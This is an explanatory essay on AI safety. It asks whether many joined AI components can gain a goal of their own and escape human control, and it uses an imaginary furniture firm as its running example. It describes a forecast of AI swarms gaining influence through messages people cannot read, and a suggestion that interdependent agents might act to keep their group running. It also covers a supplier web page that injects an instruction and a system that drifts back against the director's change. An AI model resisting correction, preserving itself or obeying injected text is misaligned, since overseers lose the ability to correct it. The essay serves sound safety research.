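# Loss of control through the gradual joining of many AI components into one controlling system

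## The idea that many AI tools could become one controlling system

Some researchers worry that companies and governments could connect many limited AI systems, one at a time and for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed, until the combined system determines most of what happens and nobody can easily take it apart. This could happen without anyone intending it, and without any single connection looking dangerous when it is made. The scenario is less dramatic than the one in most writing about the dangers of AI, which involves one very capable machine.

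The discussion needs a handful of terms, and an imaginary furniture firm will serve to introduce them.

### A firm that adds one tool at a time

In its first year of using AI, the firm buys a forecasting model, a program trained on past sales to predict how many chairs customers will want next month. A manager reads the prediction and decides what to do with it. The model is a *component*, which here means any model, tool, agent or program that does one part of a larger system's work.

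Next, the firm automates purchasing with software that reads the forecast, compares timber prices, places an order, checks whether the timber has arrived, and orders again. This software is an *agent*, an AI model run in a loop with tools and memory so that it acts repeatedly towards a task. The model itself only takes in text and puts out text. The ordinary software around it, the *scaffold*, supplies the loop, the memory, the instructions and the connection to the firm's bank. The same model may be able to do quite different things in a different scaffold, which matters when someone proposes to test "the model".

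Next the firm adds a scheduling agent that assigns workers to shifts, and then a filter that ranks job applicants so that the personnel office needs to interview only the top twenty. Finally it installs an *orchestrator*, the component that splits a task, assigns the pieces to other components and combines the results. A director types that she wants the factory ready for spring. The orchestrator requests a forecast, passes it to purchasing, has the scheduler plan the shifts, and gives her a finished plan to approve.

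The *controlling layer* is the set of AI components whose joint outputs decide what other components and people do next. The firm may well have had one before it had an orchestrator. The forecast determined the timber order, the order determined what the factory could make, the schedule showed which shifts were short, and the filter determined who got an interview. Managers signed each of these. If they nearly always signed what they were given, the four components together were already running the factory, although nobody had installed anything called a controlling layer.

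*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system without giving up more than they are willing to. The furniture firm can always cut the power. But suppose that after five years the human planners have left, the suppliers take orders only through the purchasing agent, and nobody remembers how to draw up a shift plan by hand. Switching off now means closing for a season, and the directors may prefer to keep a system they no longer like. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly describes loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, where regaining control can be expensive or even impossible. Computer Weekly says the report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet bring this about, and that the evidence was too thin to tell when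 or how they might. The report's wording leaves unclear what counts as "one AI system", so the furniture firm could be said to have one or five.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that simple parts can add up to something intelligent is much older than the worry that AI tools could join into one controlling system. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, built a theory of the mind on it in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which he meant as an explanation of intelligence rather than a warning. Ananthaswamy (2026) recounts in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* that Minsky described the mind as a society of small processes, each able to do only a simple task that needs no thought. He also called these processes agents, though they were far simpler than the purchasing agent above.

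Eric Drexler introduced this idea to AI safety debates in 2019 with a model called Comprehensive AI Services. According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from coordinating many services, each limited to its own task, than from one monolithic agent.

A year later, Richard Ngo (2020) considered groups of AGIs in *AGIs as collectives*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Ngo pointed out that even a developer who trains only one AGI will have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. He compared this with how humans took over the world from the chimpanzees, which no individual was clever enough to do but millions of people with a shared culture were. Drexler's services are specialists,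 whereas the members of Ngo's collective are much alike, each generally intelligent and perhaps with large goals of its own. The furniture firm looks like Drexler's picture if it uses five narrow programs, and starts to look like Ngo's if it uses five copies of one strong language model in five scaffolds.

Ngo was unsure whether a collective would be more dangerous than a single AGI. He expected it to be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal intelligence, because members with different goals would pull in different directions. But competition between members might push the group towards dangerous behaviour. The group might also be harder to retrain, because it is difficult to work out which member was responsible for a joint result.

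By April 2025 a bolder version was circulating online as a dated, four-phase forecast about "AI superorganisms". In the first phase, people would arrange agents into structures resembling companies. In the second, large swarms would begin to rearrange themselves with little supervision, and would spread because they were useful. In the third, swarms with different owners would start to cooperate, specialise and attack one another. In the fourth, from early 2027, AI as a whole would have more influence over the future than people. The forecast was more a story than an argument, and it offered no measurement that would show the last phase had begun. One reader objected that groups of agents might be easier to control, since people can design their structure and read the messages they send each other. That objection loses its force if the messages become unreadable, as the forecast supposed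 they would.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025), a long survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the most careful early treatment of this idea. One of the risk factors it covers is "emergent agency", where a group shows abilities or goals that none of its members shows alone. The standard example is a termite colony, which builds mounds very well even though a single termite may be unable to build one. We can also predict what the colony does by assuming it has the goal of building a mound, though it would be odd to credit a single termite with that goal.

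Hammond and colleagues used the termites to distinguish two dangers that people tend to confuse: dangerous capabilities and dangerous goals. As an example of the first, a program that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesises chemicals might together design dangerous compounds far beyond what any of them could design alone. For the second, they imagined moderation bots on a social network, each programmed only to raise engagement or to filter out content that users dislike, that together steadily shift users' political views. A group could have a goal in this sense but be bad at reaching it, or be very capable without having a goal.

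This is the only part of their report without case studies. They said they knew of a swarm of simple termite-like robots that builds structures without central direction, but of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, and of none anywhere that posed an obvious risk.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind hypothesized that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. They called this patchwork AGI.

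The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI models. A model may reason at the level of a doctoral student on one problem and blunder on an easier one. Scaffolds add to the unevenness, because a scaffold built for legal work tends to make its agent worse at other things. Agents therefore have complementary strengths, and a group that passes each task to the member best at it can handle a wider range of tasks than any single member. In the example given, a group of agents produces a financial report. Agent A splits up the job, agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts the figures from them, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes the summary.

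The hypothesis also rests on economics. The strongest models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialized ones and then need something to route work between them. Shared standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another make this easier, and Tomašev and colleagues think these standards may matter as much as the agents' skills. The change could be slow, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone connects a better orchestrator to an existing network. The combined system might not need a central orchestrator. People could also be part of it, doing narrow jobs for a collective that sets the objectives.

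If this is right, safety researchers have mostly been examining the wrong unit, the single model. Their usual methods include training a model on people's ratings of its answers, giving it a written set of principles, and monitoring the reasoning it writes down. These methods suit a world in which one institution builds the AGI, tests it and then decides whether to release it. A patchwork that forms on its own has no such developer and no release date. In the furniture firm, the forecaster passes an accuracy test, the purchasing agent keeps to its spending limits, and the hiring filter passes an audit for bias, but nobody tests all five tools together because no vendor sells them as a set.

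Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, reach a similar conclusion by considering incentives. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten keep fishing and return with a full catch, so fewer boats turn back the next time. They argue that training each agent to behave well is still necessary but gives little assurance when the environment rewards agents that behave badly. Others at Google are more enthusiastic about the idea. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect the next leap in intelligence to be social and compare it to the growth of a city. They note that corporations and states already have a collective agency that no member can fully control.

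Tomašev and colleagues propose to recognise a patchwork AGI by its ability to routinely solve tasks, across many fields, that no constituent agent can solve alone. It would therefore count against the patchwork hypothesis if a single agent reached that level of ability first, or if the advantage of groups shrank as their members improved. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a patchwork AGI would also be delayed if connecting agents stays expensive.

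The paper is out of date on the first point. It assumed that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but agents now often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination between agents as one of four paths from AGI to superintelligence, which places the contribution of groups of agents after general intelligence rather than before it.

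The second point has been measured often, and most of the results are unfavourable. *PACE* (2026) collects several hundred comparisons between groups of agents and single models. The groups did better in 37 per cent of comparisons when the single model made one attempt, and in only 24 per cent when it could make several. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes an even less favourable pattern across 260 configurations, in which coordination helps when the single agent is weak and hurts when it is strong, with the change near 45 per cent accuracy. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) concludes from its own office-software tests that orchestration mainly makes up for the limits of weaker models.

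Agents that work together must compress what they know into messages, which *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls a coordination tax. A summary cannot hold more information about a problem than the notes behind it, so a single agent with all the notes ought to do at least as well on the same budget. But *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the sceptics' proofs assume a single agent stays equally accurate however much material it is given. When its accuracy drops, splitting the work can produce much better results. Researchers completed a task of a million steps without an error by giving out one step at a time. In another case, a division of labour designed by experts raised the score of the model GPT-5 from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task where automatic methods of dividing the work had failed. This shows that a group can do much more than its members, but it also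 suggests that the right division did not arise by itself.

Size alone may not help much either. Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems fade very quickly. The introduction to his essay mentions a case that is awkward for this argument, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people credit the solution to a large swarm of agents.

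On balance, the claim that general ability will appear in groups *first* looks weaker than it did in December 2025. The claim that groups will form is almost unaffected, because benchmark scores are not the main reason for forming them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds that dividing work is best justified where the parts differ in their permissions, sensors or owners. In the furniture firm, for example, the hiring filter holds applicants' files and the purchasing agent holds the bank details. A sensible firm would keep those apart even if one model could do both jobs.

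### Three claims that come apart

The full worry consists of three claims: the joined system can do more than its parts, it has a goal that predicts its behaviour but belongs to no component, and people cannot take back control. Writers often treat each claim as if it implied the next, but each can be true while the next is false.

A group of agents can gain abilities without gaining a goal of its own. The four agents that write the financial report can do together what none can do alone. Agent B might lose its access to the news. If the report then comes out without any news, nothing in the group was steering towards a complete report. If the orchestrator finds another way to get the news, it is following its own instructions, so the goal still belongs to one component rather than to the group.

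A goal that belongs to the system as a whole does not by itself bring loss of control either. Suppose the furniture firm also makes hand-carved benches, which sell irregularly. The forecaster, which the firm tunes for accuracy, predicts their sales badly. Purchasing therefore buys little timber for them, the scheduler gives the carvers few hours, and the filter ranks new carvers low because carvers tend to leave. When the director restores the timber budget, bench production still declines because there are too few carvers. When she hires carvers, the scheduler leaves them idle. No component has the goal of dropping unpredictable products, yet assuming the system has that goal lets one predict what it will do, whichever part she changes. She can still end this in an afternoon by giving the work back to the old planners, as long as they still work at the firm.

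Without the planners and the benches, the firm is left with purchasing and scheduling systems that are mediocre, perhaps worse than the staff they replaced, and that pursue no particular goal. If going back to staff would bankrupt the firm, its directors have lost control, even though the systems have no hidden goal or remarkable ability.

The claims still affect one another. A more able system gives people more reason to rely on it, and the more they rely on it, the more they lose by stopping it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the second and third claims are linked, because agents that come to depend on one another might collectively behave in ways that keep the group running, even if no single agent would act to preserve itself.

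## What it means for a system to have a goal that none of its parts has

In the imaginary furniture firm, the joined tools kept dropping hand-carved benches whatever the director changed, although none of the tools had that aim. It is harder to say what would make this description true of a real system than to invent an example. People say that a company wants to grow or that a country fears its neighbour, usually without needing to be exact. Philosophers have argued for decades about when such statements are literally true of committees, firms and states, and more recently a few computer scientists have tried to formulate the question mathematically.

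### A decision that every checker rejects

Suppose the furniture firm lets its purchasing agent take on a timber supplier only if the wood is sound, the price is fair and delivery is reliable. Three AI checkers each judge all three conditions, and a short program counts their votes.

| | Sound wood? | Fair price? | Reliable delivery? | Accept the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
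| Checker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each checker rejects the supplier because each finds a different condition unmet. But every condition passes by two votes to one, so a program that counts the votes on each condition will accept the supplier.

The pattern comes from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), in which three workers who own their company vote on giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Pettit was generalising a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found in courts with several judges. A group in this position can follow its members' overall verdicts, but then it holds both that the supplier meets every condition and that the supplier does not qualify. Or it can keep its views consistent, usually by reasoning from its votes on the conditions,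 and accept a conclusion that all its members reject. Pettit calls choosing consistency "collectivizing reason". Pettit and the philosopher Christian List have proved a general theorem showing that such a group cannot be sure of avoiding both problems.

Pettit expects most groups to run into the problem gradually. A committee settles one matter in March and another in June, and in October it finds that the two decisions together commit it to a third, which most members would have decided the other way. An AI system could easily end up in the same position if it stores past decisions in a shared memory and its components have instructions to stay consistent with them.

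So a system can reach a judgement that none of its components shares. Pettit also argues that groups which keep their own judgements consistent are subjects in their own right, with minds distinct from their members' minds. Flanagan (2017) disputes this. He argues that a group's intentions must still follow from its members' attitudes by some rule, such as majority voting, and that the voting results then show that group agency, unlike individual agency, is non-rational. The supplier case does have such a rule, and anyone who knows it and the nine votes can work out the result. A checker that knew the rule could also block the supplier by voting against a condition it believed satisfied, and the group's verdict would then partly reflect that checker's goal. Even if Flanagan is right, an auditor who asked each checker whether it would accept this supplier would hear "no" three times and wrongly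 predict that the system would reject it.

This arrangement is still far from having a goal. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, requires three things of an intentional agent: states that represent how the world is, states that represent how the agent would like it to be, and a capacity to act on both. The three checkers and their counting program have something like a representation of the supplier, but nothing in the arrangement favours accepting suppliers. If checker A reverses its judgement of the wood, the supplier fails, and no component asks for another sample or proposes relaxing a condition. List also warns against inferring agency from cooperation. Workers on strike act together and share an intention, but in his view the agents are still the individual workers.

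### Replacing many agents with one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with a goal correctly predicts what the group does. This test does not depend on whether the members share intentions or know about one another.

Causal games are diagrams of what affects what in a situation with several decision-makers. Each variable in a diagram is a decision, a chance event or a payoff. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value. For example, today's timber price is a variable, and the way suppliers set prices is its mechanism. The mechanism of a decision is a policy, which specifies what the decision-maker does in each situation it might observe.

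An agent with a goal should change its policy when the other mechanisms change. If suppliers begin to offer bulk discounts, a purchasing agent that aims to keep costs low will place larger orders, while a program that orders forty planks every Monday will keep ordering forty.

A *rationality relation* makes this exact. It lists, for every possible setting of the other mechanisms, the policies that a rational agent with a given utility function might adopt. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use the relation called best response. Write s for the policy, c for the setting of all the other mechanisms, U for utility and E for the expected value. Then

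s is a best response to c if E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c] for every available policy s′.

A decision-maker counts as an agent with utility U if its policy is a best response in every context, including contexts that have never come up. Real AI agents will rarely meet this standard exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues allow for looser ones, such as coming within a small margin of the best response.

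To apply this to a group, one needs a detailed model with all the members in it, a coarse model with a single agent, and a way to translate between them. One part of the translation, τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the coarse one. Another part, ω, does the same for interventions, which are deliberate changes to the mechanisms. The coarse model is a valid *abstraction* if it makes no difference when one translates. Intervening in the detailed model and translating the outcome must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and running the coarse model:

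P(τ(V) | intervention y) = P(V* | intervention ω(y)),

where V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the coarse ones. This has to hold for every intervention that ω covers. If it does, and the coarse decision-maker is an agent with utility U, the group behaves as one agent with that utility.

In the bench example, the interventions are the director's attempts to save the benches. A model with a single agent that wants to drop unpredictable products would have to predict what happens after each attempt.

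### The actor and the critic

The clearest worked example is a common design for learning programs in which neither of the two parts has high reward as its goal. One part, the actor, chooses actions, and the other, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the reward the critic predicts for the chosen action. The critic's utility is minus the squared error of its prediction, so it does as well by accurately predicting a low reward as a high one.

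Take the smallest version, with two actions, two states of the world and a reward that either arrives or does not. Let s₀ and s₁ be the chances that action 0 and action 1 lead to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of reward in state 0 and state 1. The critic's best response is to predict, for each action a,

q(a) = (1 − sₐ)r₀ + sₐr₁,

which is the expected reward of that action. The actor takes the action with the higher q. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with a chance of 0.2 and action 1 with a chance of 0.9, and reward arrives with a chance of 0.1 in state 0 and 0.6 in state 1. Then q(0) is 0.20, q(1) is 0.55, and the actor takes action 1. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the critic's predictions become 0.50 and 0.15, and the actor switches to action 0. The pair has found the reward again.

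Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model without the critic, in which a single agent maximises reward, is a valid abstraction of an actor-critic pair. This solves a puzzle from earlier work: a standard way of reading incentives off diagrams of such systems suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence the state of the world, though the pair seems to have one. A safety reviewer who examined the parts separately could therefore miss the pair's incentive.

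The example is less alarming than it may sound, because engineers build actor-critic programs to maximise reward, so the system's designers have the goal even though no component does. The proof also does not cover changes to the critic, which is absent from the one-agent model. The actor and critic together pursue reward only as long as the critic keeps learning. If someone freezes the critic's predictions and then swaps the rewards, the actor continues to take action 1, even though it now brings reward 15 per cent of the time and the alternative would bring it 50 per cent of the time.

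Agents can also have exactly the same goal without forming a collective agent. For example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, both receive 1 if they both choose 0, and they get nothing if they differ. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But if each agent plays its best response to the other's choice, they can get stuck at 0 and 0, where either would lose by switching alone, so they do not form a collective agent. If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, they arrive at 1 and 1, and the pair does count as one agent. A common goal is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a collective agent, and much depends on how the members reason about each other. This could matter for AI agents in particular, since they may deal with copies of themselves or be able to inspect one another's parameters.

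### Any system fits some goal

A rock passes this test and counts as an agent if it is given a utility function that assigns the same number to every outcome, because whatever it does is then a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a constant utility yields no false predictions only because it yields no real predictions. They call an agent *non-trivial* if its response to the same observations differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock fails this condition, and so does the program that orders forty planks every Monday.

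With this definition, they prove a limit on where collective agency can emerge. Suppose that every change in the coarse model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the translation loses no information about what the collective decision-maker observes. Suppose also that each component behind the decision has a policy that would stay the same whatever happened to the other mechanisms. Then the collective is at most a trivial agent. Because no component's policy responds to changes in the other mechanisms, the components' joint response to any given observation cannot change either, and a valid coarse model must reflect this.

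This might give some reassurance to a firm that buys five finished programs and never retrains them, but not to the furniture firm, which tunes its forecaster for accuracy and so changes the forecaster's policy when customers' behaviour changes. Language models are a harder case because a model's parameters may stay fixed while an agent built on it reads about a new discount in its notes and starts to buy differently. The way the modeller draws the diagram determines whether that is a new policy or an old policy with a new observation. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the proposition as a first example of its kind and hope for a more complete theory.

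Their definition also leaves part of the loophole open. A program that changed its behaviour arbitrarily, say with the phase of the moon, would respond differently in different settings, and a constant utility would fit it as well as it fits the rock. The definition lacks a requirement that the goal help someone predict the behaviour.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures a single agent's goal-directedness by how much better one can predict its behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by guessing. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small maze with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A prediction's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. Guessing scores −0.69, and the best prediction that assumes only that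 the mouse wants cheese scores −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always reached the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions.

A constant utility scores zero on this measure, because it gives no reason to expect one direction over the other. So does any goal the system cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues point out that even a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score the same 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

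Prediction can also show how much a group acts as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total, and each country votes on its pollution level. The researchers changed how much the citizens liked pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model with only five agents, one for each country, could predict the new levels. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate changes in citizens into changes in countries, then tested it on 500 others. They compared the model's predictions with a forecast that pollution would stay at its original level.

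| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error when nothing is assumed to change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments make honest voting worthwhile, and the country maximises the citizens' total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A citizen picked at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The rule with payments was bound to do well because the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the model assumes for a country, so this row mainly checks the method. Median voting is more informative because the countries still behaved much like single agents, though the math didn't guarantee it. With a random dictator, each country acts on a different person's preferences each time, so it has no stable national goal from which to predict its actions. The simulation contains no AI models, and the countries' goals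 are blends of what their citizens want. It is evidence that collective agency can be measured and comes in degrees, but it leaves open whether groups of AI agents have any.

### Whether the goal depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measurement is objective. In their view, it shows only how well a particular model fits a system, and an observer with a different model may find a different goal or none.

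In one of their arguments, the maze has no cheese. A mouse searching for cheese then looks the same as a mouse wandering about, and the measure gives both zero. Zero is also the highest score possible in a maze without cheese, so we cannot conclude from a zero that the mouse lacks the goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the related point that outside constraints may keep a system from doing what it otherwise could.

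Their more serious argument is that a goal can always be described in more detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still go for the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. All of these descriptions fit its behaviour in the maze. The problem is harder for groups because, with two mice in the maze, each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

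Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that networks with quite different internals can serve the same goal. The networks were very simple, though, so the result is weak evidence of what better tools might find in a large language model.

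*a phylogeny of agents*, a proposal for a research programme, gives the example of a hypothetical firm run entirely by AI agents. The firm could be described as a market, as a system that predicts its surroundings or as a single utility maximiser. The choice has practical consequences, because the firm may count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

A defender of the behavioural approach can accept most of this. The observer does choose where the system ends, which goal to propose and which interventions to try. But once those choices are made, the observer has no control over whether the predictions come true. Anyone who makes the same choices and watches the same mouse will get 0.19. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work both sides start from, thought about beliefs and desires in this way. For him, a system has them if its behaviour is "usefully and voluminously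 predictable" on the assumption that it does. List draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that if social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, we have a provisional reason to think that they really are agents, much as we believe in gravity because physics cannot do without it.

Further tests can often separate rival descriptions of a goal. The furniture firm's system might be dropping products with unpredictable sales or handmade products, and benches fit both descriptions. The director could introduce a hand-woven chair that reliably sells forty a month and see whether the system keeps it. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment reveals *the* goal. For safety, it may be enough to rule out the descriptions that would lead people to act differently. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using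 the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

An older objection holds that groups do not really have goals. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces it to Velasquez, who held that only individuals with conscious minds literally have intentions, and that we speak of corporations "as if" they had them. The distinction may well matter for blame and punishment, but it makes no difference to the director, whose benches will disappear in either case.

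### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who researches systems composed of humans and AIs (Filan 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*), wants a theory that treats both the whole and its parts as agents. In *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, he considers "superagents" that consist of smaller agents, just as a corporation consists of departments, which consist of people. He says he has no satisfactory answer to what makes something a real superagent, so he falls back on Dennett's test of whether it is useful to model the collective as an agent.

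Kulveit's main claim is that AI safety lacks the mathematics for this. A good theory would use the same kind of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't do this, because a contract is not an agent. The objects should represent something like goals and beliefs, and the theory should be able to describe conflict between levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense. Causal games partly meet these requirements, since the collective in the coarse model is an agent in the same sense as its members.

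Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes it favours. To combine agents, they raise each one's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, multiply the results together and rescale them to add up to one. The product is another distribution, and therefore another agent. They then ask whether every member can be better off inside the combined agent than alone. This is impossible when there are only two possible outcomes, because what helps one member harms another. It is also impossible if the distributions are averaged instead of multiplied. With three or more outcomes, multiplying can benefit every member, though for some sets of agents no choice of weights achieves this. They developed the theory for tendencies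 inside a single neural network, and it shows that a group which benefits all its members can exist in principle, but not that one will form.

A reader's review of *Hierarchical Agency* gives a small example in which two players can each act with intent while the pair has none. Each player chooses heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. Each may have a good reason to toss, since it makes sense to be unpredictable against an opponent who is trying to guess. But no goal of the pair could make two tosses the uniquely best joint choice. The expected result of two tosses is an average over four outcomes, and it cannot be better than the best of those outcomes, which the players could choose directly.

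One commenter objected to the whole framework, arguing that the human mind is poorly modelled as a collection of agents. He said that this idea has been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists since Minsky. In his view, a person is one agent who switches between goals, which compete for attention but do not plot against each other as separate agents would. He expected early AGIs to be similar, with components that differ in ability and are not much like agents. Kulveit disagreed and expected the first AGI to be composite in much the same way as a human mind.

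The commenter may be right about minds, which would count against looking for small agents inside a single model. His objection applies less to a network of AI agents that have their own memories, instructions and bank accounts, because those parts are designed to be agents. It also doesn't rule out system-level goals. In an actor-critic pair, the critic only predicts numbers and is hardly an agent in the everyday sense, but the pair still pursues reward.

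### Criteria for a system-level goal

Many teams of AI agents have a collective goal in a harmless sense. A software team, for example, may have one agent to plan, one to write code and one to review it. These agents have no objectives of their own, as *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out, and serve the goal their designers set. Agents may also pick up goals from each other. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) interprets a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as a case of a collective's goals shifting through its own dynamics. But if the members adopt the new goal themselves, it is a goal of the components.

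The criteria below require more than synergy, since components may jointly carry information without steering towards anything. They do not require the group to reproduce, although biologists usually require this of a new individual. They also apply whether or not anyone intended the goal, so the actor-critic pair can meet them.

1. Before the test, someone has written down the proposed goal, which components belong to the system and which changes to try.
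2. When a change blocks the usual route to the outcome, the system reaches it by another route, and it does so for several different changes. The three checkers fail here.
3. The goal predicts how the system responds better than chance does, and better than ordinary explanations such as fixed habits, a shared instruction or a flaw that all the components have from their training.
4. No component has the goal, whether from its instructions, its training or another agent. An orchestrator that finds a new way to finish its assigned report fails here.
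5. If someone stops the components from adapting to one another, the system no longer steers towards the outcome, and no single component goes on pursuing it alone.

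## How tools and models are joined into a system that pursues goals

Judging whether a goal belongs to a whole system or to one of its components requires knowing where the system stores its goals. Most AI systems that firms now build store them in several places, and different people or programs can change the goals in each place. Building up the furniture firm's purchasing system one step at a time shows how this happens.

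### From a single answer to a standing operation

The simplest system is a language model that answers once. A manager asks how much oak to buy for March, the model replies "400 planks", and the program ends. The goal is in the prompt (the text the model receives), so whoever writes the prompt can change the goal. The prompt usually has two writers, because the developer adds standing instructions to the user's question. Training also gives a model tendencies of its own, which are harder to change. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) points out that a prompt describes an intention in words but gives the model no quantity to maximise.

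The next addition is a loop, in which the scaffold calls the model, carries out the step it proposes, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop needs a rule for when to stop, and that rule now contains part of the goal. A loop that stops once the timber is ordered behaves differently from one that stops once the timber is in the yard, even if the prompt is the same. The prompt also grows with every turn, so the scaffold eventually has to shorten it. A scaffold that cut the oldest text first would delete the manager's instructions before anything else.

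Tools let the agent act. To pay a supplier, the model writes a request that names the payment tool and the amount, and a separate, ordinary program checks the request and sends the money. An administrator decides which tools the agent may use and how much it may spend, which limits the goals it can reach. Tools also bring in text from outside. If a supplier's web page contains the sentence "always order the premium grade", the model may treat it as an instruction, which would let an outsider change the agent's goal.

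So far the agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. With a memory file, it can write notes at the end of one run and read them at the start of the next. After a late delivery in January, it might write "avoid the northern sawmill". In June it would still be avoiding the sawmill, although no person asked it to, and rewriting the prompt would not remove the note.

When the job grows, the firm adds an orchestrator and several workers. The orchestrator puts the tasks in a queue, and each worker takes those that suit it. The worker that compares pine prices may know nothing about the director's plans for spring. The queue now holds the working version of the goal, which the orchestrator can rewrite. If the director changes her mind, the workers continue with the old tasks until the orchestrator updates the queue. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the orchestrator's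 rules also determine how to combine the workers' results, whether to overrule a worker, what to remember between rounds and when to stop.

A checker then grades each result and sends poor work back with reasons. Its pass mark is in effect another goal, because only work that passes goes further. If the checker looks only at price, the firm will get cheap timber whatever the director wrote about quality. The developer sets the pass mark, or writes the checker's instructions if the checker is a model.

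In the systems described so far, a person starts every job. A trigger starts a job automatically, either at a set time or when something happens, such as stock running low. If an employee schedules an order for every Monday and then leaves the firm, the orders will continue. An agent with access to the scheduling software can also add triggers.

The finished system fits into a few lines:

```
when it is Monday 06:00 or stock < 200 planks:      # trigger
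    goal  = read(instructions)
    notes = read(memory)
    queue = orchestrator.plan(goal, notes)
    while queue is not empty and budget remains:
        task   = queue.next()
        result = worker[task.type].do(task, tools)
        if checker.score(result) >= pass_mark:
            notes.add(result)
        else:
            queue.add(task + checker.reasons)
        queue = orchestrator.revise(queue, notes)
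    write(memory, notes)
```

No person appears in this program, though the firm could easily add a line that waits for approval before a worker spends money.

Suppose the director decides to buy timber from sustainable forests instead of the cheapest timber. She edits the instructions, and the orchestrator plans accordingly. But the memory file still lists the cheap suppliers as recommended, and the checker still rejects any order above the old price. When the workers' first orders fail, the orchestrator reads the reasons and revises the queue, and the firm may well end up with cheap timber again, even though nobody designed the system to resist her. To prevent this, she has to change the instructions, the memory file and the checker, but she may know about only one of them.

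### Agency assembled from parts

Few of these parts would count as an agent on their own, but together they can form one. *Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) explains how by dividing agency into four ingredients. Making a cup of tea, for example, takes a goal (tea), awareness of the situation (where the kettle is), planning (go downstairs and put it on) and the ability to act (hands and legs). One person usually supplies all four, but they can come from different sources. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the goal comes from the patient's wishes and the doctor supplies most of the rest.

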